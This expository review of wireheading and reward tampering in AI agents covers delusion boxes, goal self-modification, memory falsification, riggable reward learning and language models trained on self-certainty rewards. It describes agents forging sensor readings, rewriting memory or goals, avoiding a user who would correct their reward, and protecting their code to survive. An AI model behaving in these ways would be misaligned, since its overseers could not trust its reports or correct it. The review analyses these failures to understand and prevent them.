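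Hibbard calculates that the agent will name r correctly in 99% of steps if it leaves the box off and in 50% if it keeps the box on, so it leaves the box off. Under his rules, the agent could do slightly better than 99% with the box off, because r is the previous value of s, which it has just seen, but this doesn't change its choice.

In the second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable is sure of three predictions in every four and guesses the other, so it is right in 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5% of steps. With the box on, it is right half the time.

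These agents avoid the box for two reasons. The general reason is that their learned model includes the box and predicts that forged observations will carry no information about the hidden variables, so forging them cannot raise the score. The other reason, which is not general, is that both agents have to name something that keeps changing, so they need their sensors. The cold store example shows the difference between these reasons. When the robot can run the cooler, a reading is worth 1.02 to it, and jamming the thermometer would lose that value. When the cooler is broken, a reading is worth nothing to the robot, so it has no reason to jam the thermometer or to protect it. Hibbard acknowledges that, similarly, an agent in a deterministic world would no longer need to observe anything once it had learned an accurate model, but he replies that our universe is not deterministic.

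A more serious objection is that the model may be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes that his method needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures than self-delusion. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. This is true, but the simpler failures are also easier to notice. An engineer would soon see that a robot was misjudging ordinary objects, while a robot whose model mistook forged readings for real ones could report success indefinitely.

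The model may itself come from forged data. Suppose someone jams the thermometer at "cold" before the robot takes its first reading. The store may be cold and the thermometer working, or the store may be warm and the thermometer jammed. Both models predict "cold" every time, so no number of readings will change the odds between them. Hibbard's agents initially prefer models with short descriptions, and this preference would decide between the two, probably in favour of the cold store. The robot could test the models by warming the thermometer by hand, since only a working one would respond. The agent in Hibbard's first example could run such a test because it could switch the box off. His remedy stops an agent from deceiving itself once it has a good model, but to learn that model the agent needs some observations that haven't been tampered with.

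The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model or several things at once. Improving the model later also changes the utility function. Hibbard points out that the agent may try to prevent the improvement if doing so would raise its score under the current utility function.

### Tampering as a path in a diagram

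Hibbard's examples cover two particular agents. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) looks for general conditions under which an agent has no reason to interfere with its input. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Even then, whether the agent has a reason depends on the numerical values in the model.

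In their diagram for input tampering, an observation depends on the state of the world and also on the condition of the sensor, which the agent can change. This creates the path

action → condition of the sensor → observation → reward

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already made the delusion function part of the state of the world. The function turns the reward the agent should have received into the reward it observes. An agent that sets its reward sensor to report 1 has changed that function.

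Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its input if it changes the relationship between the world and its observations beyond the range its designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but this stays within the intended range. Putting a picture in front of the lens is harder to classify, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They count this as tampering because it changes how the image relates to the features that matter for the task. What counts as tampering therefore depends on the task as well as the sensor.

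In one illustration of the problem, an agent can push diamonds and rocks around a grid. The agent sees only four tiles near it, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in a goal area. Each time the agent steps on one particular tile, a fake diamond is added to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. To get the most reward, the agent fills all four tiles in its view with fakes and walks to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

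If such an agent also uses the camera to find its way, the fakes hide its real surroundings from it. If the reward comes from a separate camera, the agent can tape pictures over that one and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this separation strengthens the incentive to tamper. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent could likewise forge the reward and leave the rest of its observation unchanged.

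One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the agent can complete the task by stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. A reward function could reward only this exact sequence, so visiting the tile with the fakes would bring no reward. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer who could write it could usually program the policy directly.

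The other remedy is Hibbard's. The reward depends on the agent's belief about the state, which adds a step to the path:

action → condition of the sensor → observation → belief → reward

The path still connects the action to the reward, so the diagram cannot rule out tampering. Some influence on the sensor should be allowed, since a robot rewarded for certainty has a good reason to repair its thermometer. To protect against tampering, the robot must discount forged observations when it forms its beliefs, as it did when it remembered the jamming.

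According to Everitt and colleagues, the reward function must interpret the belief correctly, or the agent can earn reward by reaching beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task. In the grid, the observations start out clean, and trying to add a fifth fake clears the lens. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict its observations, which is what it is trained to do. If fakes covered the lens permanently from the start, tracking the real diamonds would not improve its predictions. The same problem arises with the thermometer that someone jams before the first reading.

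The reward function must also change when the agent changes how it represents its beliefs. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that did not change with the model would reward the opposite belief. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its present model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to influence its future models if it plans as though its present model will keep choosing its actions. This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through those actions.

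These results concern what an agent has reason to do, but an agent in training may find a shortcut without reasoning about it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tested agents trained with an intrinsic reward, which comes from inside the agent instead of from the task. The agents solved the task in all 20 training runs without a "reset" action that gave them a chance to tamper, but in only 4 of 20 with the action available. Their average score with the action available was 0.136, lower than the 0.286 of agents trained on the task reward alone, although that comparison used different random seeds.

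It is less clear that the agents had learned to seek the shortcut. They used the reset more often than chance early in training, but late in training they used it on 7.9% of steps, below the 14.3% expected from random choice. The paper calls the behaviour "wireheading-like" but gives more weight to the drop in performance than to that label.

Tampering can also outlast the task in which it began. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent improves its own software, later versions inherit the altered parts, so the damage can accumulate.

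## Changing one's own memory, beliefs or goals

A robot that jams its thermometer and remembers doing so becomes no more certain, because it discounts the readings it forged. But if it deletes its record of the jamming, it will treat the next "cold" reading as coming from a working thermometer, and its belief that the store is cold will rise from 0.7 to 0.955. It can also leave the thermometer alone and write a 1 into its memory. The rule that an agent's expected later belief equals its present belief doesn't prevent either change, because it assumes an intact memory.

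The robot can predict the results of a rewrite before it acts. A rewrite does nothing to keep the store cold, but if the goal is certainty and the robot scores the belief it will hold afterwards, the rewrite counts as complete success. The designer has to decide whether the agent judges its future by its current beliefs and goals or by the ones it will have then.

### Present and future standards

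The same question arises for an agent that can rewrite its own goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that chooses, at each step, both an ordinary action and the utility function it will have from the next step on. The agent can make any rewrite at any time, and the paper examines whether it would want to.

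Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it submits the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future. Let uₜ be its utility function when it chooses, and let γ be the discount factor. The three possibilities are:

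- hedonistic: E[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁ ], which scores each step by the utility function the agent will have just after it;
- ignorant: E[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ ], which scores every step by the present utility function and assumes that the agent's present policy will choose all its later actions;
- realistic: the same sum as the ignorant one, except that each later action comes from whatever policy the agent will have by then.

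Suppose a robot scores 1 for each hour that the store is cold, with discount factor γ = 0.9, and it keeps the store cold in 90% of hours. It can rewrite its goal so that every hour scores 1. If it did, it would neglect the cooler from the next hour on, and the store would be cold in only 20% of hours.

| Value function | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 9 | 10 | gives up the original goal |
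| Ignorant | 9 | 9 | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 9 | 2.7 | resists changes by its designers |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to set its utility to 1 at every step. Its actions then no longer serve the original goal. The theorem doesn't determine whether the agent would care only about surviving to collect its score or would be indifferent to being switched off.

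The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite because it does not foresee that the rewrite will change its behaviour. An ignorant Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer because it planned as if its control program would survive any collision.

The realistic chess program keeps its goal because it predicts that a successor whose utility function gives every move full marks would play badly, and it evaluates the resulting losses with its present utility function. According to the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* had already shown that an agent will not rewrite its goal if it evaluates rewrites by its present goal and makes only those that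 bring a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do. It also does not cover other routes to the same reward. For example, the chess program could leave its utility function alone and alter the software that reports who has won.

A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in later work on reward tampering, using a grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and a user on one of the tiles will correct it if the agent passes. An ordinary reward-maximizer alters the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees how a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks.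 If the agent instead plans as though its present reward function will keep choosing its actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Like the ignorant agent, it is indifferent to changes in its reward function, which helps here but also gives it no reason to protect that function from accidents.

### Why certainty is harder to protect

The theorem about realistic agents requires a utility function that ignores the agent's rewrites of its own code, so two histories with the same ordinary actions and observations must have the same utility. A goal of seeing "cold" readings meets this requirement, but a goal of holding a certain belief does not if the agent can write to its memory, because the utility then depends on what the agent wrote there.

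A realistic robot whose goal is certainty judges future outcomes by its present scoring function. This protects the function from change: the robot would refuse to become indifferent between beliefs, because its successor might never read the thermometer again. But the function still takes the robot's later belief as its input, and a belief of 1 gets the highest score, so the robot sets its belief to 1.

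One repair is to score the belief that the robot's present update rule would reach from a true record of everything the robot did and observed. Everitt and colleagues build their belief-based rewards this way: the model that the agent has when it plans also generates the beliefs that it scores. A different repair scores the belief actually in memory, but for accuracy. The robot uses its present probabilities to predict how well its later belief will match the store, measured by the logarithmic score. In the cold store, the expected scores in bits are:

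| What the robot does | Belief in memory afterwards | Certainty of that belief | Certainty under a true record | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | −0.881 | −0.881 | −0.881 |
| Reads the thermometer | 0.955 or 0.206 | −0.425 | −0.425 | −0.425 |
| Reads it, then forgets the reading | 0.7 | −0.881 | −0.425 | −0.881 |
| Jams it, forgets the jamming, sees "cold" | 0.955 | −0.267 | −0.881 | −1.385 |
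| Writes a 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.881 | minus infinity |

The plain certainty score ranks both kinds of tampering above an honest reading, while both repairs rank the honest reading higher. But the first repair gives full credit to a robot that has forgotten what it read and could not tell its owner whether the store is cold. The second repair, the accuracy score, gives that robot no such credit because it depends on what the memory holds. However, it compares the belief with the store, so it is no longer a goal about belief alone. The robot could also make its belief accurate by running the cooler, unless the designer asks about the temperature at a fixed time.

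### Catching a false memory

An agent that knows its own policy can sometimes tell that its memory is false. Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* studies agents whose memory the environment can alter. Such an agent can compare each action in its record with the action its policy would have chosen after the recorded observations. If a robot always runs the cooler after a "warm" reading, a record of "warm" followed by no cooling must be false.

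A robot's plan to jam the thermometer and forget doing so can also fail if the robot knows its own policy. Suppose it knows that it jams the thermometer whenever it can and then deletes the record. The lack of a record is then no evidence that it didn't jam the thermometer, and a "cold" reading leaves its belief at 0.7. If it knows that it does this half the time, the reading raises its belief only to 0.801. To reach 0.955, it would also have to forget that it has this policy.

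Orseau and Ring describe an environment that can get round the check. It lets the agent act normally for a while, cuts off the last part of the record, changes the last observation that remains, and continues from there. The agent would have chosen every action in the record, so the record looks genuine however often the environment does this. A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but they argue that even with a clock, some environments can deceive reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents forever, because these agents' behaviour can settle into patterns that an environment can calculate and fake. They think a knowledge-seeking agent would be harder to deceive because nothing can consistently predict its actions, though they admit a gap in this argument.

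Unreliable memory can also make random choice valuable. In another of their environments, the agent's memory keeps returning to the same state, and the agent gets a reward only when it takes a different action from the one it took on the second step. A deterministic agent does the same thing whenever its memory is the same, so it never gets the reward. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions gets it half the time.

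### The reward-seeker that acts only to survive

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents would use the delusion box to forge their observations. In the second half of their paper, they ask what these agents would do if the environment could also change their code. They place the agent's program inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it, and an outside computer runs whatever program is there. They call this mortality, because an agent with altered code may no longer pursue its goal.

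For comparison they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They then take a simple case in which only one other program can replace the original. This "simpleton" always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to show 0. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent runs as follows:

1. While the original program runs, it makes the box report a reward of 1, the maximum.
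2. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward is 0.
3. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the program is the original one, which is also the survival agent's utility.
4. Both agents look the same number of steps ahead, so the same actions are best for both.

Suppose the agent plans 100 steps ahead and each step carries a 1% risk that something replaces its program. If it can forge a reward of 1 per step, it can expect a total of about 63. Removing the risk would raise this to 100, and nothing else the agent could do would raise it. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its program but no reason to do the work its designers meant to reward.

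The argument applies to an agent that already knows its environment and can forge its reward while still seeing the world. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from a learning agent. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because forging their observations blinds them to threats. The goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but surviving is not enough because it also has to learn.

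Survival is a poor substitute for most goals, partly because it discourages exploration. Once the survival agent believes that an action deletes its program for one step, it will never try that action again, so it will never discover if the action becomes safe.

A robot that scores its certainty at every step would be in much the same position after writing a 1 into its memory. Reading the thermometer could no longer raise its score, but the robot could still lose the 1.

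### Optimism and its price

Economists have also modelled people who gain from having inaccurate beliefs. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, start from the idea that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so an optimist is happier today. But people also act on their beliefs, and an optimist makes worse decisions. With two periods, and no discounting, a person's well-being is

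W = ½ × (expected utility by her own beliefs + expected utility by the true probabilities)

The first term is her enjoyment while she waits, and the second is what she gets on average. Her optimal expectations are the beliefs that make W largest, given that she acts on those beliefs.

An investor has one unit of money and can stake any part of it on a bet that pays even money and wins with probability 0.6. Her utility is the natural logarithm of her final wealth, so not betting gives her a utility of 0. If she believes she will win with probability q, her best stake is 2q − 1.

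| Belief that she will win | Stake | Anticipated utility | True expected utility | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (accurate) | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 0.82 (optimal) | 0.64 | 0.222 | −0.112 | 0.055 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.495 | −0.536 | −0.021 |

Moving her belief from 0.60 to 0.61 raises her anticipated utility by about 0.0043 and lowers her true expected utility by only about 0.0002. Brunnermeier and Parker show that this is typical. Near the truth, the gain from optimism grows in proportion to the bias, while the loss grows with the square of the bias, because a stake close to the best one does almost as well. At the optimal belief, the investor would do better financially by not betting, yet her well-being is higher than if she knew the odds.

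The same model can explain why someone who avoids most risks buys lottery tickets. A ticket loses money on average, but it offers a small chance of a very large prize, and the buyer can overestimate that chance and enjoy the prospect of winning. She needs a ticket to do this, because people in the model can misjudge probabilities but cannot believe in impossible events. The model could fit such purchases even if people's beliefs do not really form in this way.

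Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that sets the investor's beliefs as hard-wired and subconscious, and they assume that people cannot infer the true probabilities from their own optimism. Without this assumption, the investor could correct her belief from 0.82 back to 0.60, much as a robot that knows it jams thermometers can correct for a missing record.

The term for true expected utility limits how far the investor's beliefs can drift. A robot scored only on its later belief has no such limit. If it writes a 1 into its memory, it will leave the cooler off in a warm store, but the spoiled food will not lower its score.

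### When the agent is still learning its goal

Judging the future by present standards suits an agent that already has the right goal, but many designers want an agent to learn its goal from people as it works. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. The designer could have the agent pursue whatever goal it will have learned by the end, but then the agent has a reason to influence what it learns.

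*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. In the paper's example, a child decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent and adopting the answer as her goal. She gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if that is her goal, and 1 for becoming a doctor if that is her goal. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she asks her mother, although she learns nothing new from the answer.

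She would ask her mother even if doing so lost her 1 point under either goal, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 she would get by asking her father. But someone already settled on either goal would only lose a point by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process leads to sure losses of this kind after some relabelling of its reward functions.

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions make no difference to the goal it expects to learn. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let R̄(h) be the reward function that the process assigns after h, averaged if the process is still unsure. Then, from any point in the agent's history,

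Σₕ P(h given the past and policy π) × R̄(h)

must be the same for every policy π. This is the rule about expected beliefs applied to goals. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the child expects an even mixture of the two goals whichever parent she asks, so she cannot rig the result.

An agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can switch its goal to a win for the other side. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

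A stronger condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, treats the right goal as a fact about the world that the agent can only discover. For possible environments μ,

P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ given h)

The child's process meets this condition if her parents always agree, because asking either of them reveals which world she is in. The process fails the condition if the parents answer independently. In the world where the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", asking the mother would make banking the right goal for certain, and asking the father would make it medicine, so no single fact about that world determines the right goal.

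Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid, where each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The father stands one square from the start and the mother two. Until the agent asks someone, its goal is an even mixture of the two careers. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with an uninfluenceable agent that pursues whichever career the mother would name.

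| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by its own goal | Its score by the correct goal | The uninfluenceable agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each independent and equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

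In the middle case, the agent can predict the answer perfectly, but it gets half credit for the money as long as it never hears the answer.

The uninfluenceable agent in this experiment was built using a general method. The designer picks a fixed policy, here walking straight to the mother, and defines the goal as whatever the learning process would have produced under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written down and put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can put its own note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what the person would have written. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle uses the same idea.

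The method gives up some flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one must decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the fixed policy. The agent also still has a reason to find out what its goal is, and might forcefully interrogate the user to do so.

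## Language models trained on their own confidence

The agents in the last few examples were idealized or confined to small simulated grids. Since 2025, researchers have also trained working language models on rewards that depend only on the models' own internal state, without telling the models which of their answers are right.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and picks the next one at random according to these probabilities. Developers often improve a model's mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its probabilities, to make successful solutions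 more likely. This requires correct answers, which are expensive to obtain for hard problems. Newer methods keep the training algorithm but reward confidence instead of correctness.

### From probabilities to a reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. It scores a solution by its self-certainty:

self-certainty = average over the solution's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

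Here p is the model's distribution for the next token, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is the divergence that appeared in the formula for free energy. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, the scores for a single step, in bits, would be:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.357 | 0.620 |
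| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.242 | 2.994 |

Entropy cannot fall below 0, but self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely. Training then works as follows:

1. The model writes seven solutions to the same problem.
2. A program calculates each solution's self-certainty from the probabilities that the model produced while writing it.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
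4. The training algorithm makes the solutions with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

Other methods change only the score. Some use negative entropy averaged over the tokens, or the log probability of the tokens the model wrote. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among answers. The model answers each question 64 times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and each answer scores 1 if it matches and 0 if not. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) groups sampled answers by meaning and rewards low entropy across the groups.

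A model can be confident in almost every token it writes and still give different answers to the same question. For example, it may choose at random between two methods, then have low entropy at almost every token as it writes out the one it chose. Its answers may still split evenly between two values.

### What changes the information state

The information state in these systems is the set of probabilities the model calculates from its weights and the text so far. The share of its solutions that end in a given answer serves as a rough belief about that answer, although nothing makes this belief follow Bayes' rule.

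Two processes change these probabilities. As the model writes, each token joins the text from which it calculates the next probabilities, so working through a problem can make it more certain of the answer. The training algorithm also changes the model's weights after each batch of problems. The model does not receive its score as an input, and nothing in the method requires it to represent the score. Training can therefore make the model more certain without the model planning to become so, whereas an agent that writes a 1 into its memory might do so as part of such a plan.

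He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this change does under majority voting. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the present model. The best response to the reward is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose this factor is 9. An answer that the model gives 40% of the time rises to 86% after one full update and to 98% after two. A "cold" reading in the cold store also multiplied the odds by 9, but a "warm" one divided them by 9. Here the factor is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, and nothing ever lowers the odds.

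He and colleagues conclude that if the majority answer stays the same, repeated rounds drive its probability to 1. Real training takes a smaller step each round than this analysis assumes. They extend the analysis to the other confidence rewards and call the shared effect "sharpening", because it amplifies preferences the model already has.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion weights, on 7,500 competition problems. It is a base model, which means that it has learned to continue text but has had no further training in following instructions. They compared self-certainty with two other rewards in the same training algorithm. These are the percentages of test problems that each version solved:

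| Reward | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Reasoning about code (CRUXEval-O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics and better on code, although the training problems contained no code. As a control, Zhao and colleagues gave the same model random rewards, which badly damaged its performance, so the gains did not come merely from training on these problems.

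Majority voting produced larger gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Zuo and colleagues trained the model on the test questions, without their answers, so it had already seen the questions it was scored on. But a model trained on one set also improved on the others.

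One of their results seems to conflict with sharpening. After training, a smaller model's average accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of the original model's majority vote. If training only pushed the model towards its original majority answer to each question, it could not have done better than that vote.

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model on six problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. The highest-scoring solutions to these problems were mostly wrong, yet after training the model correctly answered two other problems that it had been getting wrong. This suggests that training on one problem can change the majority answer to another, because each update changes the weights that the model uses for every problem.

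### Why accuracy rises

One explanation is that the training brings out ability the model already has. The strongest evidence is that some methods need little or no training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* rewards low entropy on a single unlabelled problem. According to a summary in *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025), ten training steps on that problem gave larger gains than training on thousands of problems with carefully designed rewards. The same summary describes a method that improves a model's answers to scientific programming problems by lowering entropy as the model writes, without changing any weights.

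He and colleagues also trained a model on each of 25 problems separately. Its best answer changed from wrong to right on two of them and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident in the answer it had started with.

Another explanation is that the model mostly learns to present its answers properly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, counted right answers and correctly formatted answers separately for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500. Before training, the model got 291 problems right, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format. After 20 steps, it got 289 right, and all but one were in the right format. The number of right answers in the right format therefore rose from 260 to 288, while the total number of right answers fell by two. After 40 steps, the total was down to 261. (The paper gives this last figure as 235, but by its own breakdown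 that is the number of wrong answers.)

Formatting also makes some starting scores misleadingly low. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from an entropy reward on five benchmarks, but notes that some of the mathematics models began at or near zero because they followed instructions poorly. Intuitor raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, that model answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so most of this gain cannot be new mathematical ability.

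Better formatting and weak starting points do not easily explain every result. Zuo and colleagues took a model that had already had extensive training in reasoning and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%, about five more problems out of 30. The model's starting score shows that it could already present answers properly.

Zuo and colleagues also asked why training helps when the majority vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as they would have been with the correct answers as labels. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers still differ from it and so correctly earn 0, which the researchers call a "lucky hit".

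This figure can be high even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose that 10 of 64 answers agree on the same wrong value, 5 are right, and the other 49 are scattered wrong values. Those 49 correctly receive a reward of 0, so 77% of the rewards are correct. But every reward of 1 goes to the same wrong answer, so training makes that answer more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote each round.

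### Why accuracy falls again

Zhang and colleagues kept training after the early gains. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems that three models solved when self-certainty was the reward:

| Model | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

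The base model improved briefly and then became worse than before training. The instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions, got worse from the start. Only the mathematics model kept improving.

Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal as a shift from too little confidence to too much. In one example, a model must find the remainder when a tenth-degree polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, it reached the right answer, −13x + 3, but kept rechecking until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps with an entropy reward, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 steps, it added up 5x, 7x, −12x, −8x and −5x, got −5x instead of −13x, and stopped. Words that introduce rechecking, such as "but", "wait" and "check", became rarer during training. The model tends to produce these words when it is uncertain, so a reward for certainty discourages them.

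Their further claim that models with low initial entropy gain nothing is less well supported. They tested only one instruct model and blends of it with its base model. Zhao and colleagues trained a different instruct model, from the Llama family, and its score on competition mathematics rose from 43.6% to 47.6%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* also used instruct models.

Zhao and colleagues also reported that the gains from self-certainty lasted through two passes over the training problems, or about 117 steps. Zhang and colleagues used the same base model, problems and reward, but saw a decline after step 20. A broader 2026 test by He and colleagues used another small Qwen model. They tuned four training settings for each of five confidence rewards, and nearly every run eventually declined. With majority voting, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even their most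 stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, so a run that ends early may show only the gain.

How a model fails depends on the formula used to measure its confidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours short solutions, because each extra token lowers the product. Averaging over tokens favours long, repetitive solutions, because repeated text is easy to predict. Zhao and colleagues found a textual version of the dark room when they rewarded low entropy in their smallest model, which ended up writing the same character whatever the question.

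In another of their tests, a fixed copy of the original model calculated the self-certainty scores. After about 100 steps, the model being trained had begun to add a second, already solved problem to its solutions. The easy extra text raised the average score, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model calculated the scores.

Collapse also depends on how many problems the model trains on. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more. Even when the majority answer was wrong for almost all the problems in a set of 32, the model improved on other tests. The researchers suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only on those problems.

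*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to coupling between problems. Training on many problems pushes the weights in a shared direction, and the pushes add up. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The effect grew with the number of problems and with the base model's initial entropy. These results support a causal role for the coupling, but the theory's forecasts for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

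### A reward for confidence is not yet a goal of confidence

These experiments show in working systems that a score based on a model's internal state can rise while the accuracy it was supposed to indicate falls. They do not show that the trained models have certainty as a goal, because the reward is part of the training process, and a model that has learned to stop checking its arithmetic may contain no representation of certainty.

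The added problem comes closest to a strategy for raising the score, but training could have produced it without planning, since solutions that happened to include such text scored higher and so became more common. Evidence of a goal would have to come from a new situation. For example, an experimenter could give the model a method, never rewarded in training, for increasing its certainty, and test whether the model used it when doing so made its answers worse.

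### Paying for confidence in the right answer

A model's own probabilities cannot show that its most frequent answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in a vote. A small sample may miss the model's most frequent answer, which more samples can fix. But that answer may itself be wrong, and the paper finds that this error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Its method therefore addresses only the sampling error, by making more cautious updates where the vote is unreliable. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) replaces average self-certainty with comparisons between solutions, but it also derives every reward from the model's own distributions.

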